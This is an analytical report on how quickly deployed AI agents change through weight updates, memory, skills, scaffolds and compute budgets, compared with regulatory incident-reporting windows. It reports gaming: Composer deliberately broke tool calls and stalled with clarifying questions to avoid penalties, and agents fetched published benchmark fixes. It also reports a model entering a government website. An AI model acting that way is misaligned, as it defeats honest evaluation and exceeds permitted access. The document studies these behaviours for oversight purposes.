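The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance (an expected reward of 0.15) but not one with a 10% chance (−0.15). Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for follow-up suggestions elsewhere in the code. The training method, called a policy gradient, randomly varies the model's choices and adjusts the weights to make those that earn a high reward more likely.

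Cursor's training method depends on speed because its calculation is valid only for data produced by the current version of the model. Each time the weights change, Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users and collect new data. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in 2025, which allows at most 12 to 16 rounds a day. Cursor called this fast for the industry but saw room to make it much faster.

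According to Jackson and colleagues, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. The post does not describe any test that a checkpoint had to pass between rounds.

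Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, a larger model that edits files and runs commands for the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, which Cursor's website dates to 26 March 2026, that the company can ship a new checkpoint "as often as every five hours". In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, from users' work with the current checkpoint. It turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and runs the new version through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. The checkpoint goes live if performance has not dropped significantly.

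Cursor reports these gains for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests:

- edits by the agent stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often
- users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages
- response delays fell by 10.3%

These improvements are modest, and nobody outside the company has checked them. Cursor does not say how many checkpoints produced them or how many candidates failed the tests, so five hours is the shortest possible interval for Composer, and the typical one may be longer.

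Training on live usage also produced behavior that Cursor had not intended. At first the company discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a fix, the number of edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. If it had only rolled back the weights, further training with the same reward would probably have brought the behavior back.

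Cursor's model names are a poor guide to how often the weights change. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 on 18 May. In the roughly two months between them, the training system could have replaced the weights hundreds of times. Whether it did is unknown, because Cursor's post gives results only for Composer 1.5.

Evidence from other developers is thinner. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, repeats xAI's claim that Grok 4.20 improves every week from real-world usage. It dates only two releases, a public beta on 17 February and a second beta on 3 March, and offers no evidence that the weights changed in between. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers released a new model only every few months, under a new name. OpenAI's release notes show that this understated the pace, but Cursor's daily updates still seem to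 have been unusual.

Continual training may become more common. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are throwing away their most valuable data by relying on artificial training tasks instead of learning from deployment. It also presents the opposing view that a model able to keep months of work in its context could learn a job without new weights. One technical obstacle is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses old knowledge when it learns something new. According to Transformer, Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Cursor did not need that solution because it was refining one kind of work with data from a very large number of users.

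### Customers who train their own versions

A company that uses someone else's model can also change that model's weights. In customer fine-tuning, the customer trains an existing model further on its own data, such as past support conversations, and runs the new version in its own product. Cursor has done something similar on a large scale. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2 and 2.5 both build on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot has published.

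There seem to be no good figures on how often customers retrain, and the available accounts come from companies that sell retraining tools. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* gives the example of a system that sits idle for a week, starts training on Monday night and produces a candidate model several hours later. The candidate must pass the customer's tests before it replaces the current model. If the software firm in the office-agent example had worked this way, it could have replaced the agent's weights at least twice between day 0 and day 15.

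Datawizz (2026), a start-up that sells a system for retraining models, says that most teams collect data, fine-tune a model, deploy it and move on, and often have to start from scratch the next time. Its product turns daily work into training data. When an employee edits a suggested reply to a customer, the edit counts as evidence of the company's preferred wording, and a support case that a customer reopens counts as a failure. The product can also release an update in stages. Datawizz's founder says the aim is to make retraining easier, not more frequent, and the announcement gives no retraining intervals.

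Snowflake distinguishes such scheduled retraining from online learning, in which a model changes a little with each new observation. Scheduled retraining produces a separate version each time, and the customer can record each version along with its training data and test results. Cursor's method also produces separate checkpoints, although it uses live data. With either method, an investigator could in principle recover the exact weights behind an incident if someone had kept the checkpoint and recorded which one answered each request. When a customer fine-tunes a model, the customer would have to do this, and the original developer may not know that the new version exists.

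### Whether updates change dangerous capabilities

Most published measurements concern style, accuracy or success at ordinary tasks. For the authorities, it matters more whether an update can make a model better at something dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to produce a biological weapon.

Some updates have added skills and knowledge without changing the model's name. According to OpenAI's release notes, the January 2025 update to GPT-4o moved the end date of its training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and raised its scores on tests of mathematics and advanced science. The March update improved its programming. Better programming may well help with hacking too, but the notes include no scores for hacking or weapons-related knowledge, so the size of any effect is unknown.

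OpenAI did not test every update for severe risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It wrote in 2025 that it runs these tests on "potentially frontier models", meaning those that might be among the most capable. Skipping the tests for small updates would be reasonable if such updates never changed dangerous capabilities much. Cursor's small gains offer some support for that assumption, but they measure users' satisfaction with ordinary programming and come from a single developer. Neither of Cursor's posts mentions a test for dangerous capabilities.

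OpenAI's August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol came with a system card, a document that describes a model's safety training and tests. The announcement covers protections for users under 18 in the most detail. It also reports that, on an internal set of financial, medical and legal questions, the updated model gave answers with factual errors 68% less often than GPT-5.5 Instant. Because this compares Sol with a different model, it does not show what changed between the July and August versions of Sol.

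An update can also change how readily a model produces harmful content, even if the model learns nothing new. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, less than a week after deploying it. The update was supposed to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI did not say what the flagged content was. The monitoring worked because the update changed something it counted, but an increase in hacking ability might not raise any such count until somebody used it. To detect it earlier, a developer would have to run the same hacking test on successive checkpoints of one model, and neither OpenAI's release notes nor Cursor's posts report such a series of tests.

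## How quickly memory and stored skills change an agent

A developer that ran the same hacking test on every checkpoint would still miss changes that happen while the weights stay fixed. One stored remark was enough to make the office agent reject parents. Stored text can also change how well an agent works. In one 2026 experiment, the notes an agent kept about its own work doubled its success rate on a set of puzzles, but by the 400th step further updates to the notes had returned the rate to its starting level.

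### From a stored note to a different answer

A language model computes its answer from its weights and its context, which is the text that the scaffold gives it for that request. Memory works through the context. When a task ends, the scaffold has a record of the request, the agent's actions and the result. It can save this record whole, which researchers call a trajectory, or have the model write a shorter rule or summary and save that. When the next task arrives, the scaffold searches the memory for entries that resemble it and copies the best matches into the context. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe this as a loop, which in simplified form is:

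context = retrieve(task, memory, budget)

actions = model(weights, task, context)

new memory = memory + record of the task, the actions and the outcome

An agent's memory changes between rounds while its weights stay the same, so the same request can lead to different actions a month apart. In the office-agent example, the retrieval step added the preference about employment gaps to the context alongside the new applications. In longer tasks, retrieval can happen many times. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent's scaffold can build a new context at every step from documents, tool outputs and memory.

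The budget limits how much the scaffold may retrieve. Wang and colleagues normally allowed five past records per task. An agent with thousands of notes therefore uses only a few at a time, and if a test request does not resemble the recruiter's original one, the scaffold may not retrieve the mistaken preference.

### Facts, skills and shared memory

Some entries are facts about a user or an organisation, like the recruiter's preference, and mostly affect what the agent tries to do for that user. Others are procedures, which can affect what the agent is able to do. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable folder containing a file of written instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. A skill for the office agent might explain how to check a work permit. Since a skill consists of ordinary files, a customer can move it from one model to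 another.

Several agents can also read from one store. A provider might pool the lessons from all its customers, and users already exchange skills in public. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in community collections. A lesson in a shared store changes every agent that reads it, not just one customer's, much as a software release would, but no engineer has to approve it.

### Experiments in which stored text raised success

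*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ACE, a system that keeps a "playbook" of short entries, each with counters for how often it helped or misled the agent. The model attempts a task, a second call to the model extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third turns them into new entries. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole text. The researchers tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, such as email and file storage, in which an agent completes tasks by writing code.

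The control, the same model (DeepSeek-V3.1) in the same scaffold without a playbook, averaged 42.4% across four measures of task completion. After one pass through the training tasks, of which ACE's cost analysis lists 90, ACE averaged 56.8% on separate test tasks. Several passes raised the average to 59.4%. ACE did nearly as well (57.2%) when it had no correct answers to learn from and relied on signals such as whether its code ran. ACE also improved the results of GPT-5.1, a stronger model, whose average on the easier test set rose from 54.2% to 65.8% when ACE updated the playbook during the test.

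Li and colleagues measured how much skills written by people improve agents' performance on a benchmark of 87 tasks, 81 of which they estimate would take a human specialist at least an hour. They ran each task with and without skills in 18 combinations of model and harness, aiming for three attempts each time. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. On the seven cybersecurity tasks, it rose from 29.5% to 48.4%. Those tasks do not measure the ability to attack a real company, but the result is relevant to the gap in the published tests of weight updates, because a folder of text can greatly raise success at security work and a test of the model alone would miss the improvement.

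Agents have been worse at writing skills for themselves. In three of the combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skills before attempting the task, and it scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than the agent with no skills. Sometimes it never opened the skill it had written. In other cases, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or the agent confidently wrote a skill that was wrong. This weakness may not last. *Skill∞* (2026) describes an automatic method that improves a generic skill. On SkillsBench it reached 60.7%, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people, 45.5% for no skill, and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote for itself without this method.

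### Experiments in which memory made an agent worse

An agent that keeps rewriting its own lessons can lose the improvement they brought. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, which require working out the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. The agent controlled its own memory and could inspect, revise and delete any entry. The table shows its accuracy with four models, whose weights did not change.

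| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved and then declined. The researchers write that each ended at or below its score without memory, but their own figures show Claude Sonnet 5 ending eight points above it. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, gained almost nothing, and it and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost the most relative to their starting points.

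To test whether bad experiences caused the decline, the researchers also supplied correct solutions. They had GPT-5.4 update its notes one problem at a time on 33 puzzles that it could solve without memory at least some of the time. Across ten repetitions, its average first-attempt accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten rounds. On a subset of 19 puzzles, a control version that wrote its notes in a single pass over all the solutions kept a perfect score. Both versions had the same experience, so the repeated rewriting is the likely cause of the decline.

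Zhang, Lin and colleagues identify several ways that rewriting damages a memory. For example, a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies, as happened with the recruiter's remark about one urgent post.

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with other models and tasks. They ran three models through ten rounds of memory updates on three simulated benchmarks (household tasks, online shopping and science experiments) and tested them on tasks outside the training set. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, agents without memory succeeded on 40.6% of tasks on average, agents that stored rules on 49.0%, and agents that stored only the raw records on 53.5%. The best agents, at 59.9%, kept the records, wrote guidance for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards. Storing the guidance could cancel the benefit of memory. With Llama-4-Scout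 on the household tasks, the agent succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance, 26.7% when it kept it, and 29.3% with no memory.

Mistakes may also return after somebody deletes them. If the office agent's provider removes the note about employment gaps, the records of earlier screenings, in which the agent rejected parents, remain. The next time the agent summarises how this customer screens applicants, it may arrive at the same rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their evidence is a statistical association between faulty old rules and faulty new ones, so they have not shown how often it happens.

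Whether memory helps also depends on the feedback an agent gets. ACE did well on AppWorld because the simulated apps showed whether an action had worked. Its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task labeling items in financial documents, where it was given neither the correct answers nor any such signal. An agent that screens job applications gets similarly little feedback, since rejected applicants rarely tell it whether the rejection was fair.

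### How long these changes take in ordinary use

The experiments count tasks, which the table converts to working time by assuming that one customer gives its agent 20 tasks per working day, that the agent updates its memory after each task, that one step in an experiment equals one task, and that the customer's tasks resemble each other about as much as those in the benchmark. The last column instead assumes that several agents share a memory store, which receives 200 tasks in an eight-hour day. The last row comes from *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), a study of a driving agent in which errors in memory spread to later tasks unless the agent was strict about what it stored.

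| Change | Tasks | One customer's agent | Shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping: success rises from 20% without memory to 64% | 8 | Less than half a day | 20 minutes |
| AppWorld: average rises from 42.4% to 56.8% | 90 | 4.5 working days | Half a day |
| Online shopping: success is back at 20% | 128 | 6.5 working days | 5 hours |
| Puzzles: accuracy is 10 to 22 points below its peak | 400 | 20 working days | 2 working days |
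| Driving: an agent with strict selection overtakes one whose stored records are free of errors | About 2,000 | 100 working days | 10 working days |

Both online shopping rows come from one experiment that Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran with GPT-5.4-mini. An agent used at this rate could triple its success on the first day, then lose the whole gain in the second week.

These figures are rough and probably too fast for most customers, because real work is more varied than a benchmark and the agent seldom gets a clear signal of whether it succeeded. But an agent can adapt without waiting for users if its developer lets it practise on saved tasks. ACE's adaptation on AppWorld took 9,517 seconds, or about 2.6 hours. That cost analysis used one pass and a single round of reflection per task, so the headline score of 59.4% probably took longer to reach. A ready-made skill is faster still, since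 the agent can use it on the next task once a customer has copied the folder.

### Whether memory counts as learning

Some researchers object to describing any of this as learning. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared eleven official and corporate descriptions of AI agents and criticised several for claiming that agents learn. The government of New South Wales, for example, wrote that an agent "adapts continuously through learning", and the Bank of Singapore wrote that its system improves through memory. Osmond and Jego answer that a standard agent's weights stay frozen after release. What people call memory is old text, or text found in a database, that the software adds to the context. This changes no parameters, so in their view the model has not learned anything.

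They conclude that a legal rule requiring a new assessment whenever an agent "learned" would respond to a change that had not happened. The rule might also overlook what the developer does control, which is what the system stores, what the search returns, and the system prompt's instructions for using those results.

Memory and stored skills change an agent by changing the text its model reads. This helps investigators, because they can read a fault in stored text but can't read one directly from billions of weights. Memory helps some agents much more than others because the model has to be able to use what it reads. In SkillsBench, the same skills raised GLM 5.1's pass rate by 25.7 points and that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model, by only 4.1.

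Osmond and Jego's legal conclusion, that the *system* has not changed at all in such cases, is weaker because it holds only if the system is the model. They contradict it elsewhere in the same paper, where they argue that an agent's powers come from the software loop, tools and permissions around the model, and that a company which puts a freely available model in such a loop and connects it to a customer database has transformed it. A playbook that raises an agent's success rate from 42% to 59% is the same kind of change. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, also read the EU AI Act's phrase "adaptiveness after deployment" as covering the accumulation of memory.

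The objection also overstates the developer's control. The developer may decide that the agent should save users' preferences, but it did not decide to save this one. The agent wrote the note in its own words after a conversation the developer never saw.

Whether a skill is stored in an agent's weights or in its memory hardly matters when an authority wants to know if the agent can break into a company's network. The answer depends on both the model and the text it can retrieve, so testing the model with an empty memory would be testing a different system. The distinction matters more when somebody has to repair the agent, because replacing the weights would not remove the notes in its memory.

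### Why customers' copies drift apart

Copies of the office agent become different partly because customers give them different work. One firm hires only drivers, so its agent accumulates hundreds of similar notes. Another fills a different kind of post every week. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that a narrow stream of tasks makes a memory fit past cases too closely, while batches of mixed tasks lead the model to merge lessons that do not belong together. The two firms' agents may therefore become unreliable in different ways.

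Agents that do the same work can end up with different memories. On the household tasks, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave the model the same records either all at once or in small batches. The memory built in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower. Early mistakes seem to shape later rewrites of the memory, so the order in which work arrives can matter as well as its content. These experiments compared ways of feeding a memory, not agents serving real customers, so how far copies diverge in practice still has to be inferred.

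A single copy of an agent can change abruptly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied an older memory system in which the model rewrote its notes after every AppWorld task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At step 61 the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved with no notes.

A provider with 500 customers would be unlikely to notice such a collapse in its overall statistics, because it would affect different copies on different days. If five copies a day each lost ten points, the average across all customers would fall by 0.1 points a day, and improvements in other copies could hide even that. The provider's own tests would not help much if they began with an empty memory, because they would measure the agent as it is on a customer's first day. Unless the provider logs each customer's memory, it cannot tell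 when the agent changed.

A memory store shared by all customers is easier to track because each new entry reaches everyone at a known time, but mistaken entries also reach everyone. When each customer's agent has its own memory, the first sign of trouble may be a complaint from one customer about an agent that works well for everyone else, and the provider could easily assume that customer made a mistake.

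## How quickly scaffolds, tools and computing budgets change results

A new scaffold version can reach every customer as quickly as a new entry in a shared memory store reaches the agents that read it, but engineers write the scaffold and decide when to release it. In September 2026, a new scaffold raised the score of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, from 62.7% to 99.9% on one test with no change to the model's weights. Scaffold changes have usually helped coding agents much less, but larger computing budgets have greatly increased the length of the hacking tasks that agents can finish.

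### How an update changes an agent

A scaffold runs an agent in a loop. It assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, carries out the tool call that comes back and adds the result to the context. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the agent reaches a limit. Engineers can change any of these steps, for example by rewording the system prompt, adding a tool such as a web browser, keeping different parts of a long conversation, or raising the limit on the number of steps.

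If the scaffold runs on the provider's servers, the provider can switch every customer to a new version at their next request, or release it in stages, as Anthropic did with its Claude Code changes in 2026. A program on the user's own computer has to download the update first. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that most coding agents that run on users' computers update themselves or press users to upgrade.

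A provider can spend a larger computing budget on one long attempt at a task or on several separate attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an agent that misunderstands a task will often misunderstand it again. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can tell which one succeeded. A programmer can run tests, and an intruder knows whether a password worked, but the office agent gets little such feedback on its screening. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), researchers gave one fixed model more attempts and longer runs on hacking exercises. Its success rate rose significantly,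 but each increase in attempts or run length helped less than the one before.

### GPT-6 Astra on two scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals an agent has to discover by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people, who can solve every game. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds and published both sets of results on the day the model launched. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for games outside the public set, and the costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

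| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

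The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model write notes and carry them from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and, when a conversation grows long, replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction.

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explains why the scaffold matters. OpenAI's engineers noticed that ARC Prize's scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When the engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,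 and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra five weeks later support the same conclusion.

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same day, so the gap between them is not growth over time. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The technology site TNW did too, then corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement from one model to the next.

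ChatGPT and Codex already keep the model's reasoning and use compaction, so people who use OpenAI's own products did not get a better agent. The gap matters more for companies that build on the API. According to TNW, any developer can use the features behind the adapter. If the software firm in the office-agent example had been deleting the model's reasoning, one weekly update could make its agent much better at long tasks without a change in model name.

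The table also shows that the value of a larger budget depends on the scaffold. On the Standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort. On the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level, so a provider would have had no financial reason to delay switching to it.

### Gains without retraining, from 2023 to 2026

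The idea that a finished model can be improved cheaply is several years old. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques such as tool use, better prompts and scaffolds that let a model assign tasks to copies of itself. They compared these techniques by asking how much extra training would have brought the same improvement:

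compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

The gain from a technique is the amount of training computation a model would need to perform equally well without it, divided by the amount used to train the model that has it. For example, researchers taught a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation, so the gain was more than 20. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

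Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Their one-time cost was typically below 1% of the cost of the original training, although some made each use of the model up to 200 times more expensive. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other researchers' published scores, without running experiments, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Several techniques, including Toolformer's, also involve a little further training, so the estimates do not apply to scaffolds alone.

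In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) held the model fixed and changed only the scaffold. They tested seven models in three widely used coding scaffolds, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for an agent to fix. Claude Code gives the model a long system prompt and several tools, whereas mini-SWE-agent gives it a single tool for running commands. On the larger of the two sets of bugs, pass rates with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models.

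Liu and Han also reran the same scaffold without changes. On the 45 hardest bugs, this altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as switching scaffolds did. Much of the apparent improvement from a new scaffold could therefore be chance.

For some models, though, the choice of scaffold made a large difference. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it did not continue answers that reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest bugs. A scaffold can work well with one model and poorly with another, so an agent's results may change when its provider replaces the model but keeps the scaffold.

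Earlier comparisons were mixed. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, found no clear advantage for Claude Code when it estimated the same model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR resampled its results many times, and Claude Code beat METR's own scaffold in 50.7% of the samples.

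A scaffold that fails to provide something the model needs can ruin its results, while scaffolds that do the basic job well tend to produce similar results. This would explain why Astra gained so much and the coding agents so little. Liu and Han cite a similar case in which one coding scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

Access to a tool can matter more than the rest of the scaffold. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had internet access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they fetched the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access. Looking up the fix is cheating on a benchmark, but a deployed agent with a browser can look up published answers.

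### Larger budgets and harder tasks

Experiments with larger budgets have produced clearer gains, especially in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of hacking task it can complete with an 80% success rate. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lifted this horizon for the best models from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon at the 2.5-million budget doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that rate, a sevenfold rise, or about 2.8 doublings, would take developers about 13 months to achieve with new models, while a customer with enough money can get it on the next task by raising the budget.

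Extra tokens help much more on some benchmarks than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual in one fixed scaffold. The average score rose by 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but by only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used just 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models. For SWE-Bench Pro, the usual budget was already about 16 million tokens, which left little to gain from raising it to 30 million. A provider that has kept its agent on a small token budget therefore has more room for a sudden improvement than one whose agent already has a large budget.

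Hacking tasks show the same variation. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench hacking challenges it failed, yet a substantially larger budget barely improved its success rate. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but more expensive runs did not necessarily do better on a network defense exercise. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing whether an exploit runs. If so, a general increase in budgets could help attackers more than defenders.

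### How often scaffolds change

Coding scaffolds are the easiest to track because many are open source. Ben Sghaier and colleagues counted the GitHub releases of five scaffolds between March 2025 and February 2026. The table gives the average interval between releases, calculated from the number of releases per week.

| Scaffold | Releases per week | Average interval | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
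| OpenCode (Anomaly) | 18.0 | 9 hours | 3 hours |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 12.4 | 14 hours | 5 hours |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 10.3 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 10.0 | 17 hours | 14 hours |
| OpenHands CLI (OpenHands) | 1.5 | 4.7 days | 5.1 days |

For the busiest projects, the median interval between releases is much shorter than the average because releases come in bursts. These intervals understate the time between updates for ordinary users, because the counts appear to include trial versions and nightly builds. Of Qwen Code's 288 releases, only a little over 40 were stable, about one every five days. VS Code, a widely used code editor, had 0.8 releases a week over the same period.

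Most of these releases probably do little for an agent's abilities. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive versions of Qwen Code with one fixed model on 50 bug reports, twice each. The share of bugs fixed ranged from 23% to 39% with no significant trend, and with so few tasks some of that variation is likely to be chance. Average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine versions to about 668,000 in the latest. One version, released a day after its predecessor, used 52% more tokens and fixed no more bugs. It had passed all of the project's automated tests, which did not measure token use.

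Even researchers who try to keep a scaffold constant find it hard. Liu and Han used a single version of Claude Code in each run, but the versions ranged from 2.1.259 to 2.1.280 over the study.

### Scaffolds from outside the developer

Anyone who can call a model through an API or download its weights can write a scaffold for it. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that cheap enhancements would let many more people extend the most advanced models than could afford to train one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness in July 2026. By September, according to TNW, Nvidia had built a scaffold with which the model cleared every level.

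The makers of Strands, an open-source toolkit for building agents, then reported a score of 99.95% with the same model in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. Their scaffold let the agent search a log of the game and run its own code, and the agent wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. The makers tested it themselves, apparently on the public games, so the result is not directly comparable with the 30.16%. They published the code, which others can copy as they can skill files.

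A model's developer may not notice these changes. If the scaffold uses the developer's API, the developer receives the requests and can infer something from them, but it may not have the scaffold's code or know what the agent did with the answers. If the weights are public, the developer may receive nothing. Liu and Han ran two Qwen models on their own machines, and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, would have had no record of those runs. Even a developer that must reassess its model when it adds tools may never learn that a customer has added some.

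This can delay an incident report under the Code of Practice, since the developer must first learn that its model was involved. If someone else's scaffold lets an agent break into a hospital's network, the developer's staff may doubt early reports because their own tests had shown that the model could not do this. Users can also blame the wrong company. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that people who notice a decline after a scaffold update usually attribute it to the model, so they may complain to the model's developer and not to the scaffold's maker. A company that only writes scaffolds does not have to report under SB 53, because it has not trained a model.

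### What benchmark gains reveal about danger

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is little evidence of whether a system is dangerous. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize warns that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. But the Astra result shows that a test with an unsuitable scaffold can miss most of what a model can do, which is worrying if the test is for a dangerous skill.

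In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), researchers gave one fixed model the 33 Cybench hacking challenges in several scaffolds. The best single scaffold solved 15, and a system in which different scaffolds shared their findings solved 19. The gain required no new training, but a difference of four challenges could partly be chance.

Success on such exercises can also overstate the threat. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network, but the simulation lacked security features that real networks have. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. But the model's performance was still improving at the test's limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

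## Reporting windows and rates of change on one time scale

During a 15-day reporting window, a firm that updates its agent's scaffold every week releases about two new versions, Cursor could replace Composer's weights 72 times, and the best available models improve by roughly a tenth. The delay before the window starts can be longer than the window itself, because no reporting deadline can start until somebody notices the incident. When an OpenAI model entered an Australian government website in June 2026, OpenAI took about eight weeks to notice.

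### How to calculate the delay

The total delay before an authority acts, L, is the longest time to a first report plus the authority's own response time:

L = detection delay + reporting window + authority's response time

The number of updates that the deployed system receives in the meantime is then:

updates missed = L / update interval

AI models in general also improve while the report is on its way. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every T days, it grows over the delay by this factor:

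background growth = 2^(L/T)

In the office-agent example, the detection delay was close to zero and the provider used its whole window, so L had already reached 15 days before the authority acted. The scaffold changed every seven days, and 15 / 7 is about 2.1, which matches the two updates in the example. If the authority had needed another week to respond, the agent would have been three versions ahead.

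When the delay is shorter than the update interval, the formula gives a number below one, which is the chance that an update falls within the delay if updates come at regular intervals and the incident happens at a random moment between them.

### Updates missed within each window

The table applies the formula to the windows in the European and Californian rules, using update intervals from the preceding sections. It sets the detection delay and the response time to zero. The memory row assumes 20 tasks per working day, averaged over the week, with a memory update after each task.

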